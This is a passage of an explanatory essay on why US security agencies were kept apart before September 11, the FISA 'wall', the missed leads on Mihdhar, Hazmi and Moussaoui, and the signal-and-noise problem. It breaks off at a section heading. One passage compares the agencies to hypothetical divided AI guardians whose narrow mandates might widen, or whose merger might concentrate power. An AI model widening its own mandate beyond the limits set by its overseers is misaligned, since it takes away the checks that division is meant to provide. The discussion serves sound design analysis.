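# Merging Separated Security Agencies After Intelligence Failures: September 11 and What It Suggests for Divided AI Guardians

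## Why were American security agencies kept separate before 2001?

On September 11, 2001, nineteen men from al Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's Islamist terrorist network, hijacked four airliners. They flew two into the World Trade Center in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in Pennsylvania. Nearly 3,000 people died. Congress and the President set up a bipartisan inquiry, the 9/11 Commission, which in 2004 reported gaps between foreign and domestic intelligence, and between and within agencies. The popular phrase for combining clues from different places to detect a threat in advance was "connecting the dots." By the end of 2004, Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security and the post of national intelligence chief.

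Over five decades, lawmakers and attorneys general had deliberately built up much of the separation that the Commission criticised, partly to protect Americans from their own security services.

### What the CIA, NSA and FBI did

The intelligence community is the group of US agencies that collect and analyse intelligence. The Commission counted 15 in 2004, and there are 18 in 2026. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran spies abroad, analysed information from every kind of source, and carried out covert operations when the president ordered them. It was not part of any cabinet department.

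The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepted foreign communications and broke codes. The law barred it from deliberately collecting the communications of citizens, or of anyone inside the country, without a warrant. Its managers were more cautious than the law required and did not seek warrants for communications between people in the United States and foreign countries, because they believed that was the FBI's job.

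The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), part of the Justice Department, investigated federal crimes and hunted spies and terrorists at home. It had 56 field offices, and the agent in charge of each largely set its priorities. The Bureau measured performance by arrests, indictments and convictions, so a long intelligence investigation that produced none of these did little for an agent's career. In 2000, twice as many agents worked on drugs as on counterterrorism. The Bureau assigned each investigation to a single office. Bin Laden had first been indicted in New York, so most of what the FBI knew about al Qaeda was held by its New York office, and other offices were reluctant to work on cases that would earn them no credit.

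Gordon Lederman's *Restructuring the Intelligence Community* describes two divisions in American intelligence. One separated the CIA from the Defense Department, which handled satellites and signals interception. The other separated foreign intelligence from domestic security. Lederman, who had been a lawyer on the 9/11 Commission's staff, thinks the arrangement was arguably good enough for the Cold War. The Soviet bloc was slow and hierarchical, so each agency could work at its own pace and pass finished reports to the others. It was also fairly easy to tell in advance who needed which information, which suited the "need to know" rule that information goes only to people who can show beforehand that they require it. Soviet spying helped justify the rule. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold Moscow the names of American agents, and a number of them died.

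### The 1947 Act

The line between foreign and domestic work dates from the CIA's founding. President Truman dissolved America's wartime spy service at the end of the Second World War, then decided he wanted a central body to pull intelligence together. Congress created the CIA in Section 102 of the *National Security Act of 1947* (1949 printing). The section directed the agency to "correlate and evaluate" intelligence from across the government, but denied it any police, subpoena or law-enforcement powers and any internal-security functions. Other departments kept the right to collect and analyse intelligence for themselves.

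Other departments had to open their national-security intelligence to the CIA's director, to the extent that the National Security Council recommended and the President approved, but the FBI was treated differently. Its director had to hand over information only when the CIA's director asked in writing, and only if the information was essential to national security. An official who did not know that the FBI held a piece of information would have had little reason to ask for it.

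The Commission attributes the ban on domestic powers to fear of an American Gestapo and to lobbying by the FBI, whose director, J. Edgar Hoover, protected its domestic role against all rivals. It is hard to say how much of the boundary each motive explains, since both favored it.

### What the Church Committee found

The boundary did not hold. In 1975 the Senate set up a select committee under Frank Church to investigate the intelligence agencies, and the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) put numbers on what they had done at home:

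- The CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million first-class letters between 1953 and 1973. Under Operation CHAOS, from 1967 to 1973, it indexed some 300,000 people and opened files on about 7,200 Americans.
- The NSA obtained millions of private telegrams between 1947 and 1975 through a secret arrangement with three telegraph companies.
- FBI headquarters built up more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files. It investigated the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, for over twenty-five years in search of Communist ties and found nothing to contradict a first-year report that the group steered clear of them.

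The Rockefeller Commission, a presidential panel that examined the CIA's domestic activities, judged some of them "plainly unlawful".

Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI ran over 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives. Their main legal basis was the laws against planning or advocating the overthrow of the government, but the government had prosecuted no one under those laws since 1957. The committee's more lasting finding was that programs that began with a narrow target, such as foreign spies or violent criminals, kept expanding until they included lawful politics. Tom Charles Huston, a former White House aide, described the expansion from "the kid with a bomb to the kid with a picket sign", and from there to the kid with the wrong bumper sticker.

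The agencies had separate commanders and mandates, and several of them spied on Americans anyway, so this history is not a clear argument for keeping agencies apart. Sometimes they worked together, as in the 1960s, when the CIA and Army intelligence gave the FBI significant help inside the United States on legal grounds that the 9/11 Commission calls dubious. The committee put most of the blame on a lack of supervision by presidents, attorneys general and Congress. Still, the response after 1976 included both more oversight and more caution about crossing the line between foreign and domestic intelligence. The FBI dissolved its Domestic Intelligence Division, and Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines that restricted intelligence collection at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Sharing Law Enforcement and Intelligence Information* traces the legal barriers between police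 work and intelligence to a long determination to prevent government spying on Americans.

### The 1978 surveillance law

For many years attorneys general could approve surveillance of foreign powers and their agents without a judge's approval. Congress ended that with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which sent such requests to a special court. From then on the FBI had two routes to a wiretap. A criminal wiretap requires probable cause of a crime, while a FISA order requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Barbara Grewe's *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (2004), a study for the 9/11 Commission's staff, starts from the point that an investigation's label, criminal or intelligence, decided which tools agents could use and which court they went to.

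Prosecutors who lacked the evidence for a criminal warrant might press intelligence agents to get a FISA order, then use whatever turned up. Judges guarded against this by reading FISA to allow a search only if its "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence. Based on those decisions, Justice Department lawyers adopted a working rule that agents could brief prosecutors on what they had collected, but prosecutors could not direct or control the collection.

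Through the 1980s officials handled this informally. In the Ames case, prosecuted in 1994, agents and prosecutors had consulted so often that the Office of Intelligence Policy and Review (OIPR), which presents the Justice Department's FISA applications to the court, worried that a judge might find the warrants misused and that Ames might escape conviction. Its acting head, Richard Scruggs, complained to Attorney General Janet Reno about the lack of controls on these contacts and began imposing his own.

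### What the 1995 procedures required

The first written rules covered only the investigations that followed the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center. In *Instructions on Separation of Certain Foreign Counterintelligence and Criminal Investigations*, Deputy Attorney General Jamie Gorelick (1995) separated the FBI's counterintelligence and criminal work on them and required separate reports for each. One prosecutor, "walled off" from the trials, would review the intelligence for signs of serious crime and anything that might clear a defendant. Gorelick acknowledged that these rules went beyond what the law required, but she wanted to avoid even the appearance that agents were using FISA to bypass the safeguards of a criminal case.

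Four months later, in July 1995, Janet Reno (1995), in *Procedures for Contacts Between the FBI and the Criminal Division*, issued rules for the whole country. Where agents were using FISA surveillance or searches, she laid down the following:

- If the facts reasonably indicated a significant federal crime, past, present or possible, the FBI and OIPR each had to notify the Criminal Division, the Justice Department's prosecutors in Washington.
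- The FBI needed approval from both the Criminal Division and OIPR before it contacted a US Attorney's Office, the local federal prosecutors, except in emergencies that threatened life or property.
- The FBI had to log every contact with the Criminal Division, and OIPR had a right to take part in their consultations.
- Prosecutors could advise agents on how to keep a later prosecution possible. They could not tell agents how to run, continue or expand the surveillance, and both sides had to avoid even seeming to steer it toward law enforcement.

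The rules were looser when agents were not using FISA. OIPR received notice but had no veto, and Reno left out the ban on instructing agents.

Reno's procedures required the sharing of evidence of serious crime, but they restricted who could talk to whom and, above all, who could give orders. They covered only contacts between the FBI and prosecutors, so they did not forbid FBI intelligence agents to speak to FBI criminal agents.

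Mary Jo White, the US Attorney in Manhattan, who was already working under Gorelick's instructions, had objected to the draft in June. She told Reno that the FBI's choice between the two labels could be quite arbitrary, and that the best way to fight terrorism was "with as few labels and walls as possible". Reno accepted some of her edits, including one that gave US Attorneys a role in disputes over the rules, but kept the requirement for two approvals, which White had asked her to reduce to one.

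The restrictions that agents came to call "the wall" went well beyond Reno's 1995 procedures. OIPR made itself the sole gatekeeper for FISA material, a role Reno had not given it, and threatened to stop taking the FBI's warrant requests to the court if it could not control how the material was shared. The FBI's deputy director warned agents that too much sharing could end a career. Agents came to believe, wrongly, that they could share no FISA information with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that the ban covered all intelligence. The NSA also barred its reports on bin Laden from going to criminal investigators without prior approval. Gorelick later sat on the 9/11 Commission, which is a reason to check its account of the wall against the 1995 documents. The documents support its main point, that Reno required notification and left agents free to talk to each other.

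Congress's auditors at the GAO found in *FBI Intelligence Investigations* (July 2001) that coordination between the FBI and the Criminal Division remained limited, largely for fear of how a court might rule, and that the two sides still read the 1995 procedures differently. Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson (2001) confirmed in *Intelligence Sharing* on August 6 that the procedures remained in effect. Agents' misreading of them caused harm later that month, and Congress removed the wall only after the attacks. A writer at the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, inferred from Grewe's study that if the law did not cause the problem, changing it may not solve it.

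### The Director of Central Intelligence

One official, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), was supposed to see across all these divisions. Until the reform of 2004 ended the post, the DCI headed the CIA, advised the president on intelligence and managed the whole intelligence community. Lederman points out that heading the CIA conflicted with managing the community, because the DCI had to divide resources fairly among the agencies while running one of them.

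The larger problem was that the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI) had little control over money. Agencies under the Defense Department accounted for about 80 percent of intelligence spending. The DCI helped assemble the combined budget request, but once Congress approved the funds, the Secretary of Defense paid the NSA and the satellite agencies directly. The DCI could not withhold an agency's money to make it cooperate, and often did not know where unspent money was. The DCI needed a cabinet secretary's consent to move funds or staff out of an agency in that secretary's department, and could not move the FBI's funds or staff at all.

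Appointments worked in much the same way. The Secretary of Defense had to seek the DCI's agreement on a new head of the NSA, but could recommend someone the DCI opposed, as long as the president was told of the objection. The DCI could not fire the head of the NSA. The Commission concluded that a DCI's power in practice depended largely on closeness to the president, which varied from one administration to the next.

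### Sharing, coordination, consolidation

Calls to bring agencies "together" can mean three quite different things. Picture three neighbouring towns, each with its own fire brigade.

*Information sharing* means that separate agencies let each other see the information they hold, while each keeps its own command and budget. For example, three fire brigades might swap hydrant maps and reports of gas leaks, but each chief still decides where that brigade's engines go.

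*Coordination* means that a common body sets priorities or assigns tasks while the agencies remain separate. For example, several towns could hire one dispatcher to send the nearest engine to a fire, whichever town owns it, while the crews still answer to their own chiefs.

*Consolidation* moves functions, budgets or command into one organisation. The towns replace their brigades with a single one that has one chief and one payroll.

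The distinction between coordination and consolidation is older than the argument over September 11. In the 1947 Act, Congress said it intended to provide for "authoritative coordination" of the armed services under the Secretary of Defense "but not to merge them". Intelligence before 2001 involved some sharing, some coordination and some consolidation. FBI officials working inside the CIA's Counterterrorist Center shared leads with the Bureau. The DCI could state priorities, which was a weak form of coordination. The NSA was itself a consolidation, created in 1952 to unify the military services' separate signals work.

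The same choice arises for AI guardians, which would be AI systems with authority to detect or prevent some kind of catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic or an attack on the power grid. Under a proposed arrangement of divided guardians, each system would cover only one kind of catastrophe. Much as in 1947, the appeal is that no single guardian would have enough reach to become a danger itself. The Church Committee's evidence suggests that narrow mandates tend to widen unless somebody outside enforces them, and the wall suggests that people working behind a modest barrier can come to treat it as stricter than it is. Even the 9/11 Commission, while arguing for a joint counterterrorism center, conceded that such a center might "concentrate too much power in one place". If a catastrophe got past several guardians that each held a piece of the warning, would the people in charge settle for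 better information sharing, or would they merge the guardians and give up the protection that division was meant to provide?

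## What was missed before September 11, and who held the clues?

Three of the nineteen hijackers had come to the attention of American intelligence before the attacks, according to September 2002 testimony by the staff of the Joint Inquiry, an investigation by the House and Senate intelligence committees. They were Khalid al Mihdhar, Nawaf al Hazmi and Hazmi's younger brother Salem, all Saudi citizens aboard American Airlines Flight 77, which hit the Pentagon. The CIA and the NSA had leads on Mihdhar and the elder Hazmi twenty months before the attacks, and the FBI was still looking for the two men that morning.

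### From Kuala Lumpur to Los Angeles

In late 1999 the NSA analysed communications linked to men named Khalid, Nawaf and Salem. The sources were among the best anyone had on al Qaeda and had direct links to the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, which killed more than 200 people. Officials knew little more than the three first names, but they guessed correctly that the men might belong to "an operational cadre". The NSA's own database had enough information to identify Nawaf as Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Khalid. But the NSA saw its job as answering requests from users such as the CIA, and nobody asked it to look, according to the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Three 9/11 Hijackers*.

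The men planned to meet in Kuala Lumpur in early January 2000. US officials and friendly foreign services tracked Khalid on his way there, identified him as Khalid al Mihdhar and photocopied his passport. It contained a US visa, which American officials in Jeddah confirmed they had issued the previous April. The attempt to track Nawaf failed because officials in Pakistan checked departures on January 4, two days after he had probably left.

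The CIA now knew that a suspected al Qaeda operative could enter the United States. It did not put him on TIPOFF, the State Department's terrorist watchlist, or tell the FBI about the visa. CIA headquarters claimed in a January 5 cable that the FBI had his travel documents, but the Commission's staff found that the evidence suggested otherwise. Louis Freeh, the FBI's director, did hear about the operation that week, and was promised that the CIA would tell the Bureau if the case developed an FBI angle.

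Someone at the CIA drafted a report to the FBI that included the visa. *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2006), by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, the Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG), found that the draft was never sent. VOA's news story *Government Report Finds FBI Missed Clues About Terrorists Who Planned 2001 Attacks* adds that a CIA supervisor stopped an agent from sending the FBI information on one of the hijackers, which is consistent with the unsent draft.

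The FBI also had people inside the CIA's bin Laden Unit, a group of 40 to 50 within the Counterterrorist Center. Five FBI employees served there on loan during the period, and several could read the unit's internal cables. The DOJ OIG examined how they had used this access. One deputy chief had tried to read every cable, but there were too many for one person. His successor did not think reading cables was his job. An agent from the New York office opened only those whose subject lines looked interesting. The deputy chief's post was also vacant from January to July 2000, while the trail was going cold.

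On January 8 Mihdhar flew to Bangkok with Hazmi and Khallad, a senior bin Laden operative. The alert reached Bangkok too late for anyone to follow them from the airport. CIA headquarters had searched its own records for the names it had and found nothing. If it had asked the NSA for Hazmi's surname and checked it with the State Department, it would have learned that he too had a US visa, issued in Jeddah at almost the same time as Mihdhar's. On January 14 the head of the bin Laden Unit told his superiors that officials were still tracking the group, but the Commission found no evidence that anyone was.

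Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles the next day, and nobody was looking for them. The 9/11 Commission's *The Attack Looms* recounts that they moved to San Diego after about two weeks. In early March Bangkok finally reported Hazmi's full name and his flight to Los Angeles. Several people in the bin Laden Unit opened the cable, but none of them acted on it. The officer who had handled the case in January had moved to other work.

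The FBI also missed a chance in San Diego. At the end of May 2000, Hazmi and Mihdhar rented rooms in the home of an FBI informant, and they associated with a man the Bureau had once investigated. Mihdhar left the country on June 10, while Hazmi stayed.

### The meeting in New York

In October 2000 al Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen and killed 17 sailors. FBI agents in New York opened a criminal investigation and learned that Khallad had helped direct the attack. In January 2001 an informant shared by the FBI and CIA said he was 90 percent certain that a surveillance photograph from Kuala Lumpur showed Khallad. Mihdhar had therefore met one of the men behind the Cole bombing. The CIA did not resume its search for Mihdhar or tell the FBI about the identification.

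*The System Was Blinking Red*, the chapter on 2001 in the 9/11 Commission's report, gives a mundane explanation. The informant spoke almost no English, and the FBI agent on the case overseas did not understand his languages. The CIA officer, a friend of the agent, usually did not translate. The identification appeared only in internal CIA reports that the agent could not see. George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, later testified that the FBI had access to the identification from the beginning, but the Commission concluded that he was wrong.

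In May 2001 a CIA official on loan to the FBI, whom the Commission calls "John", and a colleague at the CIA reread the old cables about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight to Los Angeles. Neither of them told the FBI. John was worried about an attack in Southeast Asia. He later said that the CIA played "zone defense", watching a region, while the FBI played "man-to-man", following a person.

His interest did lead to a meeting with the Cole investigators in New York on June 11. An FBI analyst, "Jane", brought three of the Kuala Lumpur photographs and asked the agents whether they recognised another suspect. The agents wanted to know why the pictures had been taken and where the rest were. Jane did not know about the visa or the identification of Khallad, but she had NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East, which the agents already knew from the embassy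 bombings. She did not share the reports because of the NSA's restriction on passing them to criminal investigators.

A CIA analyst at the same meeting, "Dave", knew about the visa, Hazmi's flight and Khallad. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he did not volunteer it. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information, while Jane said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers. Two days after the meeting, Mihdhar received a new US visa, and he flew to New York on July 4.

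### The search in August, and the misread wall

John had asked "Mary", an FBI analyst on loan to the bin Laden Unit, to go through the Kuala Lumpur material again in her free time. She started on July 24, found the March 2000 cable about Hazmi on August 21, and saw at once what it meant. The next day the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS) told her and Jane that Mihdhar had entered the country in July, and by August 24 both men were on the TIPOFF list.

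Jane took charge of the search inside the United States. She telephoned an agent in New York, but she did not send her written request until August 28, and she marked it "Routine", which gave the office 30 days to respond. When one of the Cole agents read it and asked to join the search, she told him that the wall barred him because he was a criminal agent. She also thought he had to destroy his copy, because it contained NSA information. At his request she consulted the FBI's national-security lawyers, and she reported their view that only intelligence agents could interview Mihdhar or even be in the room. The agent wrote back that "someday someone will die" and that the public would not understand.

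The criminal agent had the stronger argument. The FBI wanted Mihdhar for his possible connection to the Cole bombing, so agents could have looked for him under their open criminal case. The NSA had approved passing its information to him, and the 1995 procedures did not stop FBI agents from talking to each other. The Commission concluded that everyone involved was confused about the rules. That is fairer than blaming one analyst, because the habit of over-caution was already years old.

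The confusion shut out the agents who knew al Qaeda best and had the most practice at finding people. The search went to a single agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. He checked New York driving-licence and criminal records and the hotel Mihdhar had named on his entry form. On September 11 he sent a request to Los Angeles.

Both men had used their real names in the United States. The Commission thought a bigger effort might have found them, but only with both skill and luck. It rejected the claim of many FBI witnesses that agents who found the men could only have followed them onto the planes, because the government could have held both on immigration violations or as material witnesses in the Cole case.

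### Phoenix and Minneapolis

Two other leads concerned flight schools. In July 2001 Kenneth Williams, an FBI agent in Phoenix, wrote to headquarters and to two counterterrorism agents in New York. He had noticed how many people of interest to the Bureau were taking aviation courses in Arizona, and he suspected that bin Laden might be sending students to flight schools. He asked headquarters to list the schools and contact them, discuss his theory with the rest of the intelligence community, and seek visa information on applicants.

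Headquarters did none of this before the attacks. The memo was addressed to the managers of its two relevant units, among others, but they did not see it until after September 11. The Inspector General blamed this partly on a poor system for assigning work and a lack of strategic analysis. The memo was also less prophetic than its reputation suggests. Williams was thinking mainly of bombs on aircraft, as in the 1988 destruction of Pan Am Flight 103, and the Commission did not believe that following his advice would have exposed the plot. Following it might have made headquarters take the next case more seriously.

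That case began in Minnesota on August 15. Zacarias Moussaoui, a French citizen, had almost no flying experience and wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. He had $32,000 in the bank that he could not plausibly explain. The FBI agent on the case learned of his jihadist beliefs and suspected he was planning to hijack a plane. Moussaoui had overstayed his visa, so the INS arrested him.

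The FBI agents in Minneapolis wanted to search Zacarias Moussaoui's laptop. They doubted they had enough evidence for a criminal warrant, so they tried for a FISA order, which required linking him to a foreign power. France supplied a link to a Chechen rebel leader, but lawyers at FBI headquarters decided that it was not enough. When a Minneapolis supervisor told headquarters that he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center, an official there replied that this was not going to happen.

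Better evidence about Moussaoui existed. Ahmed Ressam, caught by customs in December 1999 with explosives meant for Los Angeles airport, was cooperating with investigators. After the attacks, he recognised Moussaoui from the Afghan training camps. The British government learned of Moussaoui's training on September 13 and passed the information on the same day. The Commission thought either piece of information would have broken the deadlock over the search. It added that publicity about Moussaoui's arrest might have disrupted the plot.

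News of Moussaoui's arrest reached the CIA's director before the FBI's acting director. The CIA learned of the case within days, and a cable of August 24 described Moussaoui as a possible "suicide hijacker". Tenet heard about him on August 23 in a briefing titled "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but took it for an FBI matter and did not raise it with the Bureau or the White House. Thomas Pickard, the FBI's acting director, did not learn of the arrest until September 11.

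### The ten missed opportunities

The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, chapter 11 of its report, lists ten "operational opportunities" to disrupt the plot. Eight come from the cases above. Another concerns Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the attacks. In the spring of 2001 the CIA had reports about a terrorist planner called "Mukhtar". In June it heard that Mohammed was recruiting people to go to the United States, and on August 28 a cable to the bin Laden Unit reported that his nickname was Mukhtar. No one at the CIA connected these reports. The last item is the failure to connect any of the August cases with the flood of warnings that summer, when, in Tenet's words, "the system was blinking red".

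The Commission did not sort its list, but a simple rule is to ask who held the clue and who needed it in order to act:

- If one agency held the clue and another needed it, the failure was between agencies.
- If an agency could have acted on what it already held, the failure was inside that agency.
- If both things went wrong, the case is mixed.

| | Date | What went wrong | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
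| 1 | January 2000 | The CIA learned of Mihdhar's visa and neither watchlisted him nor told the FBI | Between |
| 2 | January 2000 | The CIA made no plan to follow Mihdhar's group to Bangkok and beyond | Inside |
| 3 | March 2000 | The CIA learned of Hazmi's visa and his flight to Los Angeles and neither watchlisted him nor told the FBI | Between |
| 4 | January 2001 | The CIA did not tell the FBI that an informant had placed Khallad in Kuala Lumpur | Between |
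| 5 | May 2001 | A CIA official reviewed the old cables and did not alert the FBI | Between |
| 6 | June 2001 | CIA and FBI staff withheld information from the Cole agents | Mixed |
| 7 | August 2001 | The FBI gave the search for Mihdhar and Hazmi little priority and few resources | Inside |
| 8 | August 2001 | FBI headquarters underrated the Moussaoui case, did not take it to senior officials elsewhere and did not find his al Qaeda ties | Mixed |
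| 9 | August 2001 | The CIA did not connect Mohammed with the reports about Mukhtar | Inside |
| 10 | August 2001 | The CIA and FBI did not connect Mihdhar, Hazmi and Moussaoui with the threat reports | Mixed |

Of the ten items, four are failures between agencies, three are failures inside one agency, and three are mixed. Some of these classifications are debatable. Item 8 could count as a purely internal FBI failure, since Ressam was already talking to American investigators, which would make the split four, four and two. Item 10 is mixed because by late August the CIA had all the pieces but did not combine them, and the two agencies did not work through them together either.

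By this count, seven of the ten involved a barrier between agencies, so there is a good deal of truth in the popular account. But six of the ten involved an agency that failed to use what it had, and merging the CIA and FBI would not obviously have helped with those. In June and August 2001, the wall hindered information sharing between employees within the FBI.

### What the Commission thought had gone wrong

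The 9/11 Commission grouped the failures under imagination, policy, capabilities and management, and placed its diagnosis of the missed opportunities under management. *How to Do It?*, the chapter that sets out its reforms, argues that the labels "watchlisting", "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" are "too narrow" and describe symptoms. In each example, it says, "no one was firmly in charge of managing the case". The Commission meant someone who could draw on intelligence from anywhere in the government, assign work to any agency, follow progress and raise obstacles with people who could remove them.

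When the Commission asked who had been responsible for the Kuala Lumpur case, James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine operations, said that everyone involved was. The former head of the bin Laden Unit said he had not thought it was his job to direct others and was not sure he had the authority to order the NSA to search its files. The Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

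For the same reason, the Commission judged that watchlisting Mihdhar and Hazmi would probably not, by itself, have prevented the attacks. Neither was a pilot, and al Qaeda had coped when other recruits failed to get into the country. TIPOFF was also separate from the aviation authority's no-fly list, so the two men were still able to board a domestic flight after August 24, 2001.

The Commission's staff thought that letting them in and watching them would have been more promising. In December 2000 Hani Hanjour, who would fly the plane into the Pentagon, joined Hazmi, and the two later met other hijackers in Virginia, including a member of one of the other three teams. The staff acknowledged that the FBI of the time might have lost track of them.

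The Commission's one example of the government acting together comes from the weeks around the millennium. After Jordan arrested a group of al Qaeda plotters and customs caught Ressam, the FBI shared information freely and warnings reached local police and airport managers. The agencies did this without reorganising, under pressure from a threat that was on the evening news. This is a good argument for sharing information, but a limited one, because the CIA lost Mihdhar in Bangkok during those same weeks.

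### How the other inquiries differed

The Joint Inquiry treated the Mihdhar and Hazmi story chiefly as a series of missed chances to put suspects on a watchlist, and Tenet accordingly concluded that the CIA should train its staff to do this better. The Commission's staff accepted that the Joint Inquiry's description might be literally true but called it "profoundly misleading". The description encouraged people to look for one or two careless officials at CIA headquarters, when staff at several posts had received the same cables and could have acted on them.

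The Inspector General examined the same events from the FBI's side. The review's chapter *Two September 11 Hijackers* identifies five points at which the Bureau learned, or could have learned, about the two men: the Malaysia meeting, their stay in San Diego, the identification of Khallad, the contacts with the CIA in mid-2001 and the August search. It puts some of the blame on the FBI's own arrangements. Staff on loan to the CIA had no clear duties, Bureau employees did not understand how the CIA reported information, and the FBI had no proper way to record what the CIA told it. The Inspector General found mistakes but no intentional misconduct in the FBI's handling of Moussaoui, and thought the legal case for a warrant had been unclear.

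JURIST's *DOJ report* (2005) summarised all this as missed opportunities to detect and prevent the attacks. The chapter on the two hijackers is more careful. It found no evidence that the FBI or any other intelligence agency had specific information about the plot, and the FBI's missed opportunities were chances to find those two men.

The divide between agencies also hampered the Inspector General. The office had no authority over the CIA and no direct access to its databases, so it depended on the CIA to produce records. In February 2004, well into the inquiry, its investigators learned of the unsent report about Mihdhar's visa when they noticed an unfamiliar title on a list of CIA documents that FBI staff had opened.

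## Is "failure to connect the dots" a sound explanation?

By the end of 2002 the phrase was close to an official finding. The Joint Inquiry's report used it at least ten times, according to a count cited by the law professor Craig Lerner in *Calling a Truce in the Culture Wars* (2005). Senator Richard Shelby, vice-chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, wrote that the agencies' inability to connect the dots was "the most fundamental problem". Anyone who says this assumes that the clues, laid side by side, would have revealed the plot in time. Scholars had doubted such assumptions for decades, starting with a study of Pearl Harbor.

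### Signals and noise

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter asked why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised a government with so much good intelligence. Some intercepts showed Japanese interest in Hawaii. But other intelligence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had lowered America's guard, according to the summary of her case in History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. American planners also had trouble believing that Japan would start a war it could not hope to win.

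Wohlstetter called the evidence that pointed to the real attack "signals" and the mass of irrelevant or conflicting evidence around it "noise". She wrote that a signal is "always crystal clear" after the event, but "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings" beforehand. Unlike the dots in a children's puzzle, analysts' evidence comes without numbers showing how to connect it, and most of it belongs to some other picture or to none.

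The 9/11 Commission quoted this passage as a caution to itself, and its evidence on hijacked aircraft supports her point. In August 1998 the agencies received a report of a Libyan plot to fly a plane into the World Trade Center. The next month a man walked into an American consulate in East Asia with a story about flying an explosives-laden aircraft into a US city. Nobody could corroborate either report. A year later Federal Aviation Administration analysts listed a suicide hijacking among bin Laden's options but judged it unlikely, because it would give the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.

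Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands of warnings, probably hundreds of thousands. His testimony carries some weight because he had worried about this threat himself, and in 1998 ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington.

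The Commission thought that analysts could have done some of the sorting in advance. Since Pearl Harbor, intelligence officers had developed a routine for avoiding surprise. They would imagine how an enemy might attack, list the telltale signs of the most dangerous methods, look for those signs, and prepare defences. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not apply this routine to aircraft. If it had, the Commission believed, its analysts would soon have noticed that al Qaeda needed a suicide operative who could fly a large jet, and had never had one. An analyst who knew that would have had a reason to care about flight schools. This seems right, but specialists had developed the routine mainly for the Soviet Union, and a list of everything a small group of terrorists might try would be much longer.

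### Hindsight in the laboratory

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured how far knowing an outcome distorts judgement. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), the reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how he gave Israeli students a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible outcomes. One group read nothing more. Each of the other four also read a sentence presenting a different outcome as true, so three of the four read something false. All five groups then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the passage.

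In all 24 of Fischhoff's comparisons, across different events and classes, students who had been told that an outcome happened rated it as more likely than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one class, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 percent chance of victory, while those told that the British had won gave them 57 percent. Hearing the result also changed which facts students thought mattered. Those who believed the British had won thought it important that British officers had "learned caution only after sharp reverses", while those who believed the Gurkas had won did not.

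In his second experiment, he told students the outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third, he asked students who knew the outcome to guess the answers of students who did not, and the guesses were 8.7 points too high. A commission of inquiry has much the same task, since it must judge what officials could have seen before anyone knew the outcome.

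Later attempts to repeat the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, found no significant difference among 431 Brazilians, and a difference of only 0.12 standard deviations when they pooled all their comparisons. Both failures tested for a link with depressive symptoms, so they may not be fully independent. A survey, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in many laboratory and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, so the Commission's caution to itself probably did little good.

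Still, the students who heard of a British victory raised their estimate to 57 percent, and very few people in any group said 100 percent. If the bias affects investigators the same way, it makes clues that already had some value seem more valuable than they were.

### Ten real reports in ten thousand

Noise would be a problem even for analysts with no bias at all. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that analysts receive 10,000 reports, of which 10 concern a real plot. These analysts are very good. They flag 90 percent of the real reports, which is 9, and only 2 percent of the other 9,990, which is about 200. That makes about 209 flagged reports, and the share that is real is

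$$\frac{0.90 \times 10}{0.90 \times 10 + 0.02 \times 9{,}990} \approx 0.043$$

or roughly 4 percent. Real plots are so rare that 2 percent of everything else swamps 90 percent of them. Statisticians call the starting proportion, here 1 in 1,000, the base rate.

Now a second agency offers to share what it has. The result depends on what it shares:

| Hypothetical case | Flagged reports | Of which real | Share real |
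|---|---|---|---|
| One agency: 10,000 reports, 10 real | 209 | 9 | 4% |
| A second pile with the same mix: 20,000 reports, 20 real | 418 | 18 | 4% |
| A second pile with nothing relevant in it: 20,000 reports, 10 real | 409 | 9 | 2% |
| No second pile, but the second agency checks the 209 flagged reports against independent information, equally accurately | 12 | 8 | 67% |

Adding a second agency's reports uncovers more real threats if those reports contain any, but it doubles the number of flags to investigate and does not make any one flag more likely to be real. That likelihood rises only when the second agency has its own information about the same people. Even then, the information adds little if both agencies got it from the same informant. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, accordingly distinguishes independent from correlated signals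 in modelling when an analyst should raise the alarm.

### The case that some failures are inevitable

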